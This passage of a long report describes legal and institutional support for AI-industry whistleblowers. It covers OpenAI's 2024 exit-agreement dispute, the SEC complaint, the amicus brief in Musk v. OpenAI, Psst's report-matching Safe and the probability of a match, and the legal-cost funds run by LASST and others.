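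By 4 June OpenAI had conceded much of the first demand. The last demand was the boldest, and the only one that would have released Kokotajlo from the confidentiality terms that still limited him. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called it "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff publish secrets on their own judgement, that some of those secrets could be dangerous, and that AI companies had let staff voice worries publicly because staff kept company secrets. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signers, also thought this demand was "asking a lot".

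The letter drew the opposite criticism too. CASMI, a Northwestern University centre that studies machine intelligence safety, found it baffling that people who feared for society had written about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of describing the dangers. Kokotajlo faced the same complaint on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and was uneasy when the hosts pressed him for specific examples.

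Both criticisms have some force, but the critics were asking for incompatible things, because an insider who respects confidentiality, as Achiam wanted, will usually sound vague. Free lawyers could help former employees find out how much they could safely say, but couldn't remove their confidentiality obligations. Some signatories may also have been vague because they had nothing specific to disclose. Neel Nanda, who signed while working at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing in particular to warn about and wanted the right to exist before anyone needed it.

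Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Neither was the independent organisation the signers had asked for.

### Stephen Kohn's complaint to the SEC

Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, was running a separate case. One or more whistleblowers asked the firm whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were legal. Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that set up the SEC's whistleblower programme, and might also break federal laws against obstructing justice. The firm filed a complaint on behalf of "one or more employees or former employees", asking the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they might have discouraged people from reporting.

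Kohn's firm sent the SEC's chairman a follow-up letter about the complaint on 1 July 2024, so the complaint was made somewhat earlier than the July date given by AIWI and others. Kohn's clients remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Lessig also represented any of them.

The SEC complaint was narrower in scope than Lessig's work. Dodd-Frank protects reports to the SEC, so a successful complaint could have led to a penalty against OpenAI and a ban on terms that discourage such reports, but it would not have given anyone the right to criticise the company in a newspaper. The complaint had the advantage of not depending on who had signed, since the alleged violation was OpenAI's use of the agreements. A large penalty could also have produced a whistleblower award, and Kohn's firm could have taken a share of it, while Lessig had no comparable prospect of payment.

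The SEC has not announced any action over the complaint. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in July 2024, citing the complaint and the press reports. Senator Grassley wrote in August to ask about changes to the agreements and any SEC investigation. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against the reports it protects. Kohn's National Whistleblower Center endorsed the bill.

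### Who made OpenAI change its terms

OpenAI gave way in May 2024. These are the events in order, mostly from AIWI's account.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo refuses to sign and leaves |
| Mid to late April | OpenAI's staff notice the equity clause, by the company's own account |
| 11 May | Kokotajlo reveals what he expects to lose |
| 17 May | Vox reports the terms, and OpenAI contacts Kokotajlo within three hours |
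| 18 May | Altman promises that OpenAI will not cancel vested equity |
| 22 May | Vox publishes leaked documents |
| 23 May | OpenAI writes to former employees about their equity and the non-disparagement terms |
| 4 June | The "Right to Warn" letter appears |
| Mid-June | Lessig has fifteen clients and talks of litigation |
| By 1 July | Kohn's firm has complained to the SEC |

The press deserves most of the credit for OpenAI's concession. Altman's promise came a day after Piper's first report, and the message to former employees came a day after her second. Lessig first approached Kokotajlo after the first report, so he had at most six days to influence the company before it wrote to former staff. He may have contacted the company privately in that time, but nothing public suggests it. In mid-June he still expected OpenAI "eventually" to clarify its position on vested equity, which suggests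 he had not won the concession himself.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the clause had existed since 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. If so, his team noticed the problem before Vox reported it, at about the time Kokotajlo refused to sign, and perhaps because he refused. But OpenAI did not publicly withdraw the threat until after Vox's report.

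Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published incorporation papers for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity, which gave the company sweeping power over employees' units. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023. His signature made his denial look worse, though it does not prove that he had read the relevant passages. OpenAI wrote to former employees the day after Vox published the papers.

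Staff pressure also mattered, though its effect is harder to separate from that of the reporting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes that employees had been raising concerns since the first Vox story. Piper's second report depended on people willing to leak documents, and Kokotajlo had helped start the affair by giving up what he believed was most of his wealth.

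OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees from the non-disparagement terms, and OpenAI promised to drop those terms from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

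OpenAI did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. The lawyer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this added benefit would make such an agreement enforceable. Whatever OpenAI's reason, the people it did not release probably had the weakest legal case for ignoring the terms.

It is also unclear how many people received a release. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that the agreements were secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because of one or for other reasons. The post invited former employees who were free of such agreements to say so publicly, which would make the silence of others slightly more informative. AIWI counts five people who have confirmed a release, but the true number is probably much higher, since most people have no reason to announce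 one.

Lawyers more plausibly influenced some of what followed. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which now states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Kohn's complaint was about this issue, and five senators wrote to the company between the complaint and the policy's publication. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, another AI developer. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced in July that the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June, three days before the "Right to Warn" letter appeared.

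### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Lessig was still acting for former employees in 2025. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, Lessig asked the federal court in Northern California to accept an amicus brief from twelve former employees. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case inform the judge. The group included Kokotajlo and three other named signers of the "Right to Warn" letter. A commenter who had read the court docket noted in *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief* that Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free speech law, had also appeared for the group.

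The twelve argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit commitments that had attracted them to the company. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) treated the brief as support for Musk, though most of the group had worked on AI safety or policy and had their own reasons to care about the company's structure. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and that it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

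*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a sworn declaration. Markov said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Markov's job at a competitor is a reason for caution, but he also said that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

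Under the old exit terms, a statement like Markov's could have cost a former employee all of that equity. Now twelve people had put their names to a court filing against the company, though some of them still held its equity. This is better evidence that the 2024 concession worked than the five publicly confirmed releases.

On 1 May 2025, twenty days after Lessig filed the brief, the judge refused to accept it. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al*, explained in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues. She was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so further facts from outsiders are little use. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, when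 Musk was asking her to block the restructuring while the case continued.

Markov's evidence could still have mattered if Musk's lawyers had called him as a witness, but he would have been helping Musk's case and answering OpenAI's questions under oath. A free lawyer can prepare someone to testify but can't decide whether they are called. In the same order, the judge allowed Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to continue without the former employees' help.

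Less than two weeks after Lessig filed the brief, former employees also joined academics, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, in an open letter against the restructuring, Fortune reported. They published it online and sent it to OpenAI's nonprofit board.

### What the lawyers could not win

No court ruled on the exit agreements. OpenAI's concession was good for the people it covered, but it also removed much of the dispute that a judge would have needed to rule. The legal arguments about wages and surprise terms are therefore as untested as they were in May 2024, and another company can still give departing staff similar terms. A company can also change its mind about a voluntary concession, and Mowshowitz complained in June 2024 that OpenAI had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old terms.

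AI companies have made uneven progress since then. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, only Anthropic received full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero.

Nobody is publicly known to have received money for equity they gave up. Kokotajlo apparently didn't need it, because OpenAI said it had cancelled no vested units. The company's promise did not help people whose equity had not vested. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, says the company fired him in 2024 after he gave the board a memo about weak security. He says staff told him the memo was the reason he was fired instead of warned. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information.

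He was about to reach his cliff, the date on which an employee's first equity vests, and stood to lose close to $1 million. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. To recover it, he would have had to prove retaliation, and OpenAI already had an official reason for the dismissal on file. A contingency lawyer taking a third of the recovery for $200,000 worth of work would have needed about a 60% chance of winning to break even.

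## Psst and the matching of confidential reports, 2024–2025

In September 2024 Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst, a nonprofit that offers insiders free lawyers and tries to spare them from having to be the first to speak out. Former OpenAI employees who shared Kokotajlo's worries knew to contact him because he had already spoken publicly, but most insiders have no such person to call. Psst's main tool is the Safe, an online deposit box where an employee can leave a concern and ask that nobody act on it until a colleague reports something similar.

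Petras, like Gibson, had come from The Signals Network, and Scorah had run Lioness, a group that helps people publish accounts of wrongdoing at work. Gibson said in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* that they had met people with important information, "but not enough to risk everything".

### Why insiders wait for someone else

The theory behind the Safe comes from *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012), a law review article about sexual harassment at universities. The article gives two reasons why a victim may be willing to complain second but not first. A lone accuser is easy to discredit and takes all of the retaliation, while a second accuser has someone to back her up. A victim may also be unsure whether what happened to her was harassment, and hearing that others objected to the same behaviour can settle the doubt. If every victim waits for another to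 complain, nobody does. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins who wait at the edge of the ice because the first into the water might meet a killer whale.

Both reasons apply to AI companies, where the doubt may be the stronger of the two. No law defines an adequate safety test, so an engineer who thinks a test was too weak may wonder whether she has misunderstood it. It would help her a lot to know that a colleague had independently reached the same view. Even Mark MacGann, who leaked the Uber files and now sits on Psst's board, waited many months hoping that colleagues would step forward first.

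Another difficulty is that each employee at a large company may know only part of the story. Gibson described an example in Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025). During the war in Gaza, three people at Meta each had part of the evidence about how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group, and the story never came out.

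As a remedy, Ayres and Unkovic proposed an information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and passes it on only when a condition is met, such as the arrival of a second report about the same person. Someone who deposits a report doesn't know whether hers is the first, so the special risk of going first disappears. The reports are also more believable, because a person who didn't know about an earlier report cannot have copied it. If the two give the same details, each supports the other.

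### Leaving a report in the Safe

The Safe opened to technology and government workers on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Visitors first see questions about whether they are using a work computer, phone or network, and instructions for clearing the browser and switching to a personal device. Scorah said that many people make their worst mistakes before they realise they are whistleblowers.

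The visitor can then ask to speak to a pro bono lawyer immediately, anonymously if she prefers, or tell Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports a similar concern. Psst has also planned an option to store information and decide later, but it was not working when GIJN tested the Safe.

Next she picks her industry, employer and subject from drop-down menus and writes her account. It can be very small, and Psst's *About Us* gives the example of a single worrying line of code. Psst does not accept large dumps of documents through the Safe, according to AIWI's *Psst*.

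Psst's lawyers look for matches themselves. When they find one, they ask the depositors whether they would like advice about going forward together, and put them in touch only if both agree. The pair can then take their information to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, or start a lawsuit. If they choose the press, Psst looks for a reporter who specialises in the subject, and hopes to offer a fuller story than a single tip would.

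Psst asks for consent after a match, whereas Ayres and Unkovic advised sending matched complaints to the authorities automatically. They reasoned that people who can still back out may deposit false claims just to learn who else has complained. Psst's choice is probably better for AI insiders. An engineer's report may breach her confidentiality agreement, and few engineers would deposit anything if a stranger's deposit could trigger its release.

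The risk Ayres and Unkovic had in mind remains, though. A manager could pose as a worried employee, ask for notice of any match and learn that a real complaint exists. He would not get the other person's name unless she agreed to talk to him, but in a team of five he might guess it.

Waiting for a match can also cost a depositor money. The False Claims Act reserves its award for the first person to file, so an employee with a fraud case who waits can lose the award to a colleague who files sooner. Retaliation claims have deadlines, which can pass while a depositor waits. Ayres and Unkovic suggested that the people running an escrow warn depositors when a legal deadline is close, so that depositors can turn the deposit into their own complaint. A lawyer who has promised to do nothing before a match can hardly give that warning.

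### When an escrow helps

An escrow can draw complaints from people who would not complain alone, but some who would have complained openly may deposit their complaint and wait forever. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university to see which effect was larger. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain alone, that 15% of the others would use an escrow if there was one, and that 5% of those willing to complain alone would use the escrow instead. Under these assumptions, the escrow raised the chance that a harassing professor faced an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%.

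That modest gain rests on guesses, because Ayres and Unkovic chose the numbers after informally asking professors and students. The simulation is more useful for showing what the result depends on. If 70% of victims would complain without an escrow, having one reduces the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%. Even when only 10% would complain alone, the gain disappears once about three in ten of those victims deposit a complaint in escrow instead. An escrow therefore works best where most people would otherwise stay silent and the wrongdoing has more than one witness.

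In the simulation, nearly 75% of deposits were never matched when two reports were enough to release them, and 97.1% were never matched when the escrow required three. Ayres and Unkovic tried hundreds of other assumptions and concluded that a threshold of two, which Psst also uses, was likely to work better than a higher one.

Psst seems to have avoided turning open complaints into silent ones. Gibson told GIJN that most people who contacted Psst in its first year wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. This is good for those people, but it leaves fewer deposits in the Safe to match.

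Gibson says Psst loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, an encrypted service for American college students who have experienced sexual assault. Callisto matches reports that contain the same unique identifier for an attacker. Problems at a company are harder to match, because two engineers may describe the same faulty test in quite different words. GIJN gives no figure for how often Callisto finds a match.

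Ayres and Unkovic report results from escrows built for other purposes, and they vary widely. At Yale in 2004, 773 people entered 5,143 names of fellow students they wanted to date, and the system found 856 couples, so about a third of the entries had a match. Nebraska let people in lawsuits deposit sealed settlement offers. They deposited 252 offers before the state dropped the scheme in 2004, and only one case settled that way, apparently because the other side usually made no offer. Dating and lawsuits are poor guides to whistleblowing, but the same mechanism can succeed or fail depending on how many people use it at the same time.

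### Twenty employees with the same worry

Suppose that 20 employees of an AI company share a worry about a model, and each of them independently has a 5% chance of depositing it in the Safe. The chance that nobody deposits is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that exactly one person does is about 38%. The remaining 26% is the chance of at least two deposits, which is what a match requires. In general, if each of *n* employees deposits with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

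1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If each person's probability of depositing a report rises from 5% to 15%, the chance of a match among 20 people rises from 26% to 82%. The table also shows the chance of a match when only five people know about the problem.

| Chance that each employee deposits | Chance of a match among 20 | Chance of a match among 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 26% | 2% |
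| 10% | 61% | 8% |
| 15% | 82% | 16% |

Take-up matters so much because a match needs two people to deposit. When few employees do, tripling their share can much more than triple the chance of a match, as it does for the group of five. Group size matters for the same reason. If a company cuts the number of people who know about a danger from 20 to five, the chance of a match falls from 82% to 16%, even if those five are just as willing to deposit. Gibson thinks technology companies responded to Frances Haugen's disclosures by locking down information and watching employees more closely.

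The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but often they won't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team hears about Psst, in which case each person deposits with probability 30%, and a 50% chance that nobody hears about it. Each person's average probability of depositing is still 15%, but the chance of a match falls from 82% to about 50%, because half the time nobody deposits. Extra publicity does little for a team that is already almost certain to produce a match. Where few people deposit, publicity works better concentrated on one team than spread over several. One team of five at 15% has a 16% chance of a match, while three such teams at 5% have about a 7% chance between them.

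The example also assumes that Psst recognises that the two reports are about the same thing and that both people agree to continue. If half of the depositors would back out when a lawyer contacts them, the 15% drops to 7.5%, and the chance that at least two go forward falls to about 45%.

Psst's first-year results were far from the favourable end of the table. It received roughly 100 requests for support, 55 of them through the Safe. Gibson told GIJN that the matching had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled those of an anonymous colleague, but could not give details. One matched pair would be two of the 55 depositors, or under 4%. The rate among people waiting for a match must be higher, since many of the 55 had asked for a lawyer straight away.

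Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year. If the same share of requests came through the Safe as before, and from a similar mix of employers, Psst could expect about four times as many matches from twice as many deposits, because 55 deposits can be paired in 1,485 ways and 110 deposits in 5,995 ways.

### Who can read a deposit

Deposits are end-to-end encrypted, which normally means only the sender and the intended recipient can read them. The recipient here is Psst, and TIME reported that a lawyer there has access to the decryption key. A depositor who asks Psst to wait for a match therefore relies on the lawyers' promise not to read her report before then, because nothing technical stops them.

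An adversary could also sue Psst to obtain the key. Attorney-client privilege protects what is in the Safe, but only against opponents who respect the law. TIME noted that the Safe runs in a web browser, which makes it slightly easier to attack than an app such as Signal, because users must trust both their browser and the server that hosts the page. Micah Lee, an engineer on Hush Line, the open-source tip line on which Psst built the Safe, acknowledged these trade-offs but thought the tool filled a gap. Hush Line carries messages in only one direction, so Psst and the depositor have to move to Signal for any further conversation.

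Changing the software cannot remove the risk of retaliation once a group speaks out. Gibson accepted all these limits but argued that the existing situation is worse because it relies on a shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers. She said there would not be enough of them.

Psst addresses the problem of the key by preventing its own lawyers from reading reports before they match. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, by Trapp, describes prototypes that Psst worked on with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab in 2025. In the lab's matching system, the employee's device encrypts her report, splits it into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. No single server can read or rebuild the report. When a second report arrives about the same company and subject, each server sends its fragments to Psst. If enough servers detect the match, Psst can combine the fragments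 and decrypt the reports.

A court order against Psst alone would then produce nothing readable before a match, because Psst would have the key but not the encrypted report. After a match, Psst's lawyers could read the reports and would again rely on privilege to keep a court from obtaining them.

The system can miss matches because its servers compare labels, not the reports themselves. If one engineer files her concern under safety testing and another files the same concern under misleading investors, the system will miss a connection that a lawyer reading both would see. Gibson has sketched a version in which a closed language model would compare the reports, and no human would see a report before it matched another. The model would need to process the reports privately, which it could do in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's processor that hides data even from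 the machine's owner. Users would then have to trust the chip makers, some of which have sold chips with security flaws.

The lab also worked on verifying that a depositor works where she says she does. Psst can't email her work address, because her employer could see the message. In one prototype, the employee receives a random shopping list and sends it from her work account to her personal one, which would look like an ordinary email to anyone monitoring her account. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, which she can use to prove that she has a company address. This would keep out pranksters and spam, but not a manager posing as a worried employee, who also has a company address.

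These improvements have come slowly. Before the Safe opened, Psst planned to release a second version in early 2025, according to the Manifund funding appeal *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*. Staff were still matching reports by hand that August, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). By mid-2026 Psst was advertising on its staff page for an engineer to build the next version with secure hardware, on a contract of about three months. People who used the Safe in 2025 therefore had to trust Psst's lawyers.

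### Staff, money and lawyers

Psst had five employees in August 2025. By mid-2026 it listed four staff, two of them lawyers, and a law student on a summer fellowship. In its appeal on Manifund, Psst reported $400,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Fund, a regional charity, and $16,000 from individuals. That is about $83,000 for each of the five employees, before any spending on software or publicity. The founders declined to tell Columbia Journalism Review who their individual donors were. Jones reported that a private technology foundation also funded Psst.

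Psst does not charge its clients. Its own lawyers give the first advice, and it also has a network of outside lawyers who work pro bono. Some of these lawyers will take a case on contingency if the client could win money, for example because the company fired her for raising concerns internally. The free advice matters most to employees who still have their jobs and have nothing to sue over yet.

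Psst suits many AI insiders better than Whistleblower Aid or The Signals Network, both founded in 2017. Whistleblower Aid requires at least a suspicion of lawbreaking, while Psst also takes concerns about conduct that is legal but important to the public, which Psst says describes almost everything in AI. Unlike The Signals Network, Psst does not expect people to have thought about disclosing anything publicly. Gibson is licensed to practise in California, and Psst's staff attorney is licensed in New York and Washington, D.C. Psst also has a small fund for whistleblowers' costs.

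GIJN noted that Psst was available only in English, and AIWI adds that the service does not take cases involving classified information. Psst refers individual employment disputes to other lawyers, so an engineer fired after a private argument with her manager might get little more than a referral, unless the argument concerned something the public should know.

### The cases

In its first case, Psst helped a group of former Microsoft employees reveal that the company was selling AI to oil companies while promoting the same technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. Holly Alpine, one of them, told the story under her own name in The Atlantic. Gibson told TIME that acting as a group had protected the employees, because Microsoft could not immediately tell who had provided the information and so had no single person to punish.

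With Psst's help, three former employees of The Knot, an American wedding website, took to The New Yorker their allegations that the company had cheated its advertisers for years. According to its *Blog*, Psst also helped protect John Williams, who described the inner workings of two American militias to ProPublica.

Psst's best-known client from a large technology company is Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp. He sued Meta, WhatsApp's owner, alleging that it had ignored serious security flaws in the service. GIJN reports that Baig was one of the 55 people who used the Safe. Psst advised him on his disclosure, became his legal counsel and helped him find an employment lawyer who would bring the case at no cost to him.

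None of these people is known to have found the others through the Safe. The Microsoft group was already working with Psst before the Safe opened, Baig sued alone, and Psst has not mentioned a match in its accounts of The Knot. The Microsoft colleagues did have the safety in numbers that Gibson described, but they had found one another without an escrow. Psst's public record looks like that of a small, free law office with good press contacts, and the one match Gibson has mentioned remains confidential.

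No publicly named Psst client comes from a company whose main business is AI. The Microsoft case was about who bought the technology, and Baig's was about the security of a messaging app. The vast majority of Psst's clients want to stay anonymous, so it may well have helped people at AI companies without this becoming public. Ed Pierson, a Psst board member and former Boeing manager who warned about the 737 MAX, gave the clearest account of how matching could help in a case about danger. He believes that if he had been able to connect with other Boeing employees, the public might have learned earlier what was going wrong across the company, and lives might have been saved.

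## Grants for legal costs, from 2025

Psst's lawyers can advise an insider for free, but someone still has to pay if her case goes to court. A lawyer who works on contingency, for a share of the winnings, leaves many of the bills to the client. For example, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum sought money for a lawsuit against the head of an AI company. According to its author, the plaintiff was the victim of a crime by that executive and had a reputable law firm working on contingency, but still needed money for filing fees, the lawyers' travel, depositions (sworn interviews before a trial) and expert witnesses. The author also listed cybersecurity for the plaintiff and key witnesses, counselling, a publicist, bodyguards and a move to a safer home.

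Donors had to take a lot on trust because the author named neither side, gave no total and said that explaining the case fully would interfere with it. Time to file was also running out. The plaintiff promised 10% of any winnings to the AI safety and governance community, and the author promised to return or donate any leftover money. The 10% may have appealed to donors, but it would also have let the defence ask a jury whether the plaintiff's supporters stood to gain financially from the verdict. Since the appeal named nobody, outsiders cannot tell whether the plaintiff ever filed the suit.

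A permanent fund with its own lawyers avoids some of these problems. The lawyers can hear the facts in confidence before they spend anything, and the insider does not have to ask for help where her opponent can read it. By November 2025, AIWI listed three funds for AI insiders, one each from Psst, The Signals Network, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit. Only LASST's fund is solely for AI cases.

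### LASST's fund

Tyler Whitmer founded LASST in 2024. He writes in his Manifund profile that he spent over 15 years as a litigator at a big American law firm before looking for more meaningful work. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, he became general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruism groups. He had expected a short, part-time job but stayed full-time for a year.

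Most of LASST's work is advocacy in its own name. *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, a donation page, describes the group going to court and campaigning over catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. LASST helped write the Encode brief that the judge accepted in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, and helped organise a coalition that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

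According to AIWI's *LASST*, the fund can pay for almost any legal work that arises from a good-faith report of a danger from an AI system. This includes advice before a disclosure, lawsuits that the insider brings, defence against retaliation and responses to subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony). LASST will also pay for technical consultants if the lawyers need them. Insiders don't have to show that they need the money. Relatives and journalists who support an insider can apply too, but LASST considers their finances.

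Paying for an insider's defence matters because people who raise concerns can face large legal bills even if they don't start a case themselves. iSchools, an association of university departments that study information, describes how a company sued the researcher Chelsea Polis for a million dollars after she criticised its device. Federal judges dismissed the case, but she had to defend herself first.

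LASST will not help anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking. The difficult cases will involve engineers who were allowed to read documents but copied them in breach of their contracts. An employer may call this theft of trade secrets, and LASST's lawyers would have to form their own view before paying.

The fund may no longer be open. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, an online directory entry last modified in April 2026, lists it as "Inactive" without explaining why. However, the directory contains mistakes about related groups. Its entry *The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)* lists Psst as AIWI's parent organisation, but AIWI is a project of Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German nonprofit. The directory also gives a Harvard research centre as the address of AIWI's guide to the funds.

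AIWI still listed LASST's fund in July 2026, with instructions for applying. LASST's donation page does not mention the fund, but its text seems to date from 2025, because it describes OpenAI's restructuring as unfinished. In November 2026, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a widely read Astral Codex Ten post, recommended Psst to AI staff who want to report something or resign, and did not mention LASST. The fund is probably open but not very active. An insider could email LASST to check.

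AIWI does not say how large the fund is or whether it has paid anyone, and neither does LASST on its donation page. Other funds disclose more. A legal aid fund for people who expose research misconduct announced in 2024 that it would give up to $25,000 per grant, enough for about 62 hours with a lawyer who charges $400 an hour.

LASST's own fund is probably small, judging by its known income. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, awarded LASST $100,000 in 2025 and pledged another $50,000 in matching funds, which a donor normally pays only if others give too. If LASST had spent the full $150,000 on insiders' legal fees, it could have paid for seven cases at the bottom of AIWI's range of $20,000 to $200,000, but not for one at the top. An online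 fundraiser for LASST and the Midas Project, another group that presses AI companies to be accountable, had raised $490 from five people. LASST may have other large donors.

### What the three funds pay for

The table compares the funds' terms as AIWI lists them, drawing for Psst on AIWI's *Psst.org*.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | AI insiders, and people who support them | Current and former technology insiders, with priority for AI and other technology cases | Individuals in technology, AI, health care, finance and other fields |
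| Countries | United States legal matters only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Financial need | Not considered for insiders | Case by case | Case by case, including assets |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Court fees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical experts | Yes, as part of legal work | Investigation costs | Not listed |
| Living expenses | No | During proceedings | Yes, but not long-term |
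| Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Career help | No | Yes | Yes |
| When the money comes | Usually after the expense | Can be before | Preferably before |

All three funds decide case by case and can refuse anyone. AIWI's information about Psst is inconsistent. Its comparison of the funds describes Psst's payments for outside lawyers as limited, but its profile of Psst says the fund can cover any expense. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists Psst as covering only the United States and the United Kingdom, so an engineer in Paris should check with Psst before relying on its fund.

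LASST prefers to reimburse insiders for expenses they have already incurred, though it can pay earlier if circumstances require it. An engineer who has just lost her salary may not have $20,000 in cash to spend while she waits for reimbursement, even if she owns valuable shares, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The Signals Network prefers to pay in advance, which would suit her better, but it considers assets, so the same shares could count against her.

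LASST pays only legal costs, so its clients have to find money for rent, security and counselling elsewhere. Psst and The Signals Network can help with these, though help with living expenses is only temporary. AIWI suggests that LASST might pay the lawyers while another fund pays for therapy or living expenses.

No fund says it replaces lost equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost almost $1 million when OpenAI fired him, more than six times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole award to LASST.

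### A question for experts before a disclosure

AIWI refers people to these funds but does not have one of its own. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, former technology entrepreneurs, started it in early 2024 under the name OAISIS. Its staff help insiders choose a support group, and they find AI experts for groups that know more about whistleblowing than about AI. Conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged, so it tells people asking for a referral not to describe their concern. AIWI also campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and during that campaign it received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company whose name is not public.

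On 12 December 2024 the founders launched Third Opinion, a free service for people who are unsure whether they have anything to report. Koch said in OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) that without a safe way to get an outside view, AI researchers and engineers were "left wondering if their concerns are warranted".

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an insider can put a question to experts. She submits the question through the Tor browser, which hides her location, and leaves out any confidential information. AIWI gives her login details but does not store email addresses, so she gets no notifications and has to check for replies every day or two. AIWI's staff then invite her to an anonymous call, with her camera off, to improve the question and discuss which experts to ask. Each expert has to accept confidentiality terms before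 seeing the question. The answers can take several weeks, and she can send follow-up questions through AIWI. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, whose company does not publish the results of its tests on AI models. He asks whether it should, and AIWI's staff help him turn this into more useful questions, such as when a company would be right to keep such results private and what other leading companies have published. Tom suggests two researchers to answer them, and AIWI adds a third. About three weeks later he has answers he can use to persuade his team to change its policy, and he has not disclosed anything.

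The experts in this example judge a general question without learning what Tom's company did, so they would not know if it had a good reason for keeping its results private. AIWI also tells insiders to make sure that a knowledgeable colleague reading the question could not work out who had asked it. That is easy for Tom, because many companies face the same choice. An engineer worried about an experiment that only her team has run might be unable to ask anything useful without revealing who she is, so the service may work worst for the newest dangers.

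AIWI recommends that an insider disguise her writing style with a language model that runs on her own computer, so that the text never leaves her machine. AIWI has acknowledged that a court could still force it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, which is another reason to keep confidential information out of them. Experts may also use the questions to inform their own published research, as long as nobody can tell where the idea came from.

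Deletion protects the insider but also destroys evidence that could help her. Many whistleblower laws protect people who had reasonable grounds to believe that something was wrong, and an independent expert's opinion could help her prove that she did. She can keep her own copy, but the employer's lawyers might later demand it.

At that point, an expert working with the insider's lawyer, under legal privilege, can be more useful. According to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, AIWI can introduce the experts it has already found to her legal advisers where the law allows. LASST's fund could then pay for the experts' time.

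### From the first message to a grant

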